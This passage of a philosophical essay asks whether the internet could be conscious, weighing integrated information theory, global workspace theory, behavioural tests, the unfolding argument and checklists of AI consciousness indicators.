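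Researchers therefore use substitutes, the most successful of which is the *perturbational complexity index*. An experimenter sends a magnetic pulse into someone's brain and records the electrical response on the scalp. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, so the recording is hard to compress. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or looks much the same everywhere. Barrett and colleagues insist that the index is a proxy for Φ, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living, and not an approximation. An approximation has a known maximum error, but no such limit is known for this index.

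Engineers could try something similar by disturbing a few routes and compressing a record of what followed. But doctors can interpret the index because they have tested it on many people who could say whether they had been conscious. Engineers couldn't test their measure this way, because there is only one internet and nobody knows of a time when it was definitely conscious or definitely not.

### Why Tononi and Koch deny that crowds are conscious

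Under Tononi and Koch's *exclusion postulate*, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Without this rule, two people having a conversation might form a third mind if their interaction produced some integration. In one illustration, five small groups of connected elements each have a Φ of 0.19. When the groups are weakly linked, the combined system has a Φ of 0.03. It is slightly integrated, but its Φ is lower than that of each group, so each group has a tiny experience and the combined system has none. Tononi and Koch conclude that two people talking don't share a mind, and neither do the citizens of the United States.

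On this theory, an internet user can infer from her own experience that no larger conscious system of people and machines includes the brain processes behind that experience. For her to be conscious, the system in her brain must have a higher Φ than any system that overlaps with it. I infer this from the postulate, and it doesn't exclude a conscious system made only of machines.

Tononi and Koch's reasoning gives little support to that possibility either. They argue that even an accurate simulation of a human brain on a digital computer wouldn't be conscious like us, because the computer is only a collection of much simpler systems, such as transistors, each with minimal Φ. This undermines Koch's 2012 argument from the number of transistors. Koch had also begun to qualify that argument by 2013, in an interview that Carvalho (2014) quotes. He said that whether the internet is conscious depends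 on how integrated it is, and that its computers switch rapidly between connections, whereas the parts of a brain stay connected. But he still thought it felt like something to be the internet.

The exclusion postulate also has strange consequences. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot measures that one more postal vote would make it integrate more information than a human brain. On Tononi's theory, that vote could make every voter unconscious without changing anyone's behavior. A conscious internet could likewise make its users unconscious.

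Even a high Φ might not indicate much experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have an arbitrarily high Φ even when all the gates were inactive. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space. If so, someone who could calculate the internet's Φ would still not know whether the internet had anything like a mind.

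### A global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the main rival, *global workspace theory*, in 1988. He compared the mind to a theatre in which many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for a small stage. Whatever reaches the stage becomes available to the other processes, which can use it for speech, memory or decisions. On this theory, being conscious of something means having it on the stage.

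To apply the theory to the internet, we would look for a stage of this kind. It would need a limited capacity, so that items compete for it. It would also need to send the winning item to most of the specialised parts, and those parts would need to use it. Route announcements meet some of these conditions, since they spread to nearly every network and change what the routers do. But they don't compete for a small stage, because routers store around a million routes at once.

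News is a better candidate for a workspace. Stories compete for limited attention, and occasionally one reaches most of the world within hours. Banks, governments and families then act on it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about the United States, where people and groups compete for influence and send their results around the country. But on most days, thousands of audiences follow different stories. The competition also takes place largely in people's heads, and each person already has a workspace.

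The two theories lead us to examine different things, and they can give opposite answers about the same machine. Patheos' *Will computers ever become conscious?* summarises Koch's example, in which someone scans a dead woman's brain and recreates it on a computer. On global workspace theory, she would be conscious again inside the machine, whereas Tononi and Koch would say the machine feels next to nothing.

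A third view is that consciousness may depend on being alive, which would make the biology in the earlier comparison with insect colonies relevant again. Seth takes this possibility seriously in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Pigliucci leans the same way and borrows John Searle's analogy that a computer can simulate every step of photosynthesis without producing any sugar. But a simulated calculator really does add, so the analogy supports this view only if consciousness is more like sugar than like addition, and the two sides disagree about that.

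### Conversation and mirrors

In *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski asks how we would know if the internet became aware of itself. The familiar tests for awareness don't help much.

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The internet as a whole can't take the test because it doesn't write messages of its own. A chatbot might pass, but the result would apply only to the chatbot, just as a person's answers over a telephone wouldn't count as the telephone's. Turing also meant the test as a substitute for asking whether machines think, and a machine could converse well without feeling anything.

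In Gordon Gallup's mirror test for self-recognition, from 1970, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to investigate the mark. The test requires a body, eyes and some interest in one's appearance, and dogs generally fail it. We could invent a version for networks by secretly changing a file and seeing whether the system detects the change. But many ordinary security programs, which nobody thinks are conscious, would pass because they compare their own files with a stored record and report any difference.

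### Two circuits that behave alike

A more sophisticated behavioural test might not help either. Two circuits could each switch a lamp between on and off whenever someone presses a button. The first stores the lamp's state and feeds it back in at the next press. The second, built to handle at most ten presses, has ten switching units in a row, each passing its result to the next. The lamps behave identically for any series of up to ten presses, but the first circuit contains a loop and can have a Φ above zero, while the second has no loop, so its Φ is zero.

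Tononi and Koch accept that, in principle, a network without loops could match a human brain's behaviour for a limited number of time steps and pass the Turing test. They would call such a network a perfect zombie.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this to object to theories like Tononi's, which base consciousness on causal structure. Their objection is now known as the *unfolding argument*. Scientists judge whether someone is conscious by what she says and does. A looped system and its unfolded copy say and do the same things, so no experiment that relies on this evidence could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or beyond scientific testing.

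Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that the argument assumes a kind of behaviourism. Researchers also know their own experience directly, and can look for structures in the brain that correspond to it. Physicists apply theories they have tested elsewhere to the centre of the sun, where they can't check them, but those theories have no rival that fits all the same evidence and gives the opposite answer. The comparison therefore gives less support to a theory of consciousness that has such a rival. In 2021 Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued that the problem affects many other theories too, whenever a system's reports could stay the same while what the theory implies about its consciousness changed.

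The unfolding argument shows that we could agree completely about what the internet does and still disagree about whether it feels anything, because we hold different theories of consciousness. It doesn't show that the internet is unconscious. The internet is full of loops, so its Φ needn't be zero.

### Slow minds and hidden minds

A conscious internet might also think too slowly for us to notice. Schwitzgebel imagines planet-sized aliens whose parts take hours to signal to one another, and sees no good reason to deny that they are conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that a thought takes 30 steps, and that in each step some parts respond to others. If each step takes a hundredth of a second, the thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the parts are people who answer after an hour, it takes 30 hours, and if they are institutions that answer after a month, it takes two and a half years. We might see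 a few steps of such a thought and take them for ordinary correspondence. Slowness is a less plausible reason for missing a thought carried out by machines alone, since a signal can reach the other side of the world in about a tenth of a second.

A conscious internet might also hide its mind. If it did so perfectly, we would see exactly what we would if it had no mind, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and no observation could be evidence either way.

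But that doesn't make silence worthless as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the internet is conscious, and that one in ten conscious internets would stay silent. After years of silence, she should put the chance at

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.001 / 0.991 ≈ 0.1 percent

Her belief in a silent mind started at only 0.1 percent and has barely changed. She can't keep the original 1 percent by deciding afterwards that the mind must be hiding.

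The calculation depends on what fraction of conscious internets would be silent, and Koch's view implies that nearly all of them might be. He told Slate that a conscious internet might have no survival instincts, because it didn't evolve by competing with others. Without them, it would have no reason to contact us or resist a shutdown. So Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown, which counted slightly against Kelly's smart superorganism, is no evidence against an internet that merely feels. Koch's version could be true, but it is very hard to test.

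### Tests on brains and checklists for AI

Researchers have begun to test theories of consciousness against each other. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed in advance on each theory's predictions. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of things like faces and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

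Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Supporters of workspace theory expected a burst of activity at the front when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony and mostly didn't find the second burst. Some other predictions succeeded, so the results didn't decide between the two theories.

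Each of these predictions links a theory to particular parts of the human brain, and the internet has no visual cortex or frontal lobes. A failed prediction may mean only that the theory's supporters chose the wrong part of the brain. The researchers could also compare the recordings with what the participants said they saw.

Checklists for AI systems come closer to what we would need. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, including a workspace with limited capacity, the ability to monitor one's own perceptions, and learning to pursue goals. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Some of the same researchers published an updated version of the method in 2025. The list is based on the assumption that the right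 computations are enough for consciousness, so it leaves out Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which they are not. Someone who accepts that theory would learn little from finding that a system had many of the indicators.

The method also assumes that we know which system we are examining. An AI model has a definite architecture that researchers can inspect. The internet contains AI systems that may have some of the indicators, and if we include its users, it contains billions of people who have all 14. By that count, a bus with passengers would have all 14 too. To apply the list to the internet itself, someone would first have to show that the internet as a whole has a single workspace or monitors itself, and doesn't just contain people and programs that do.
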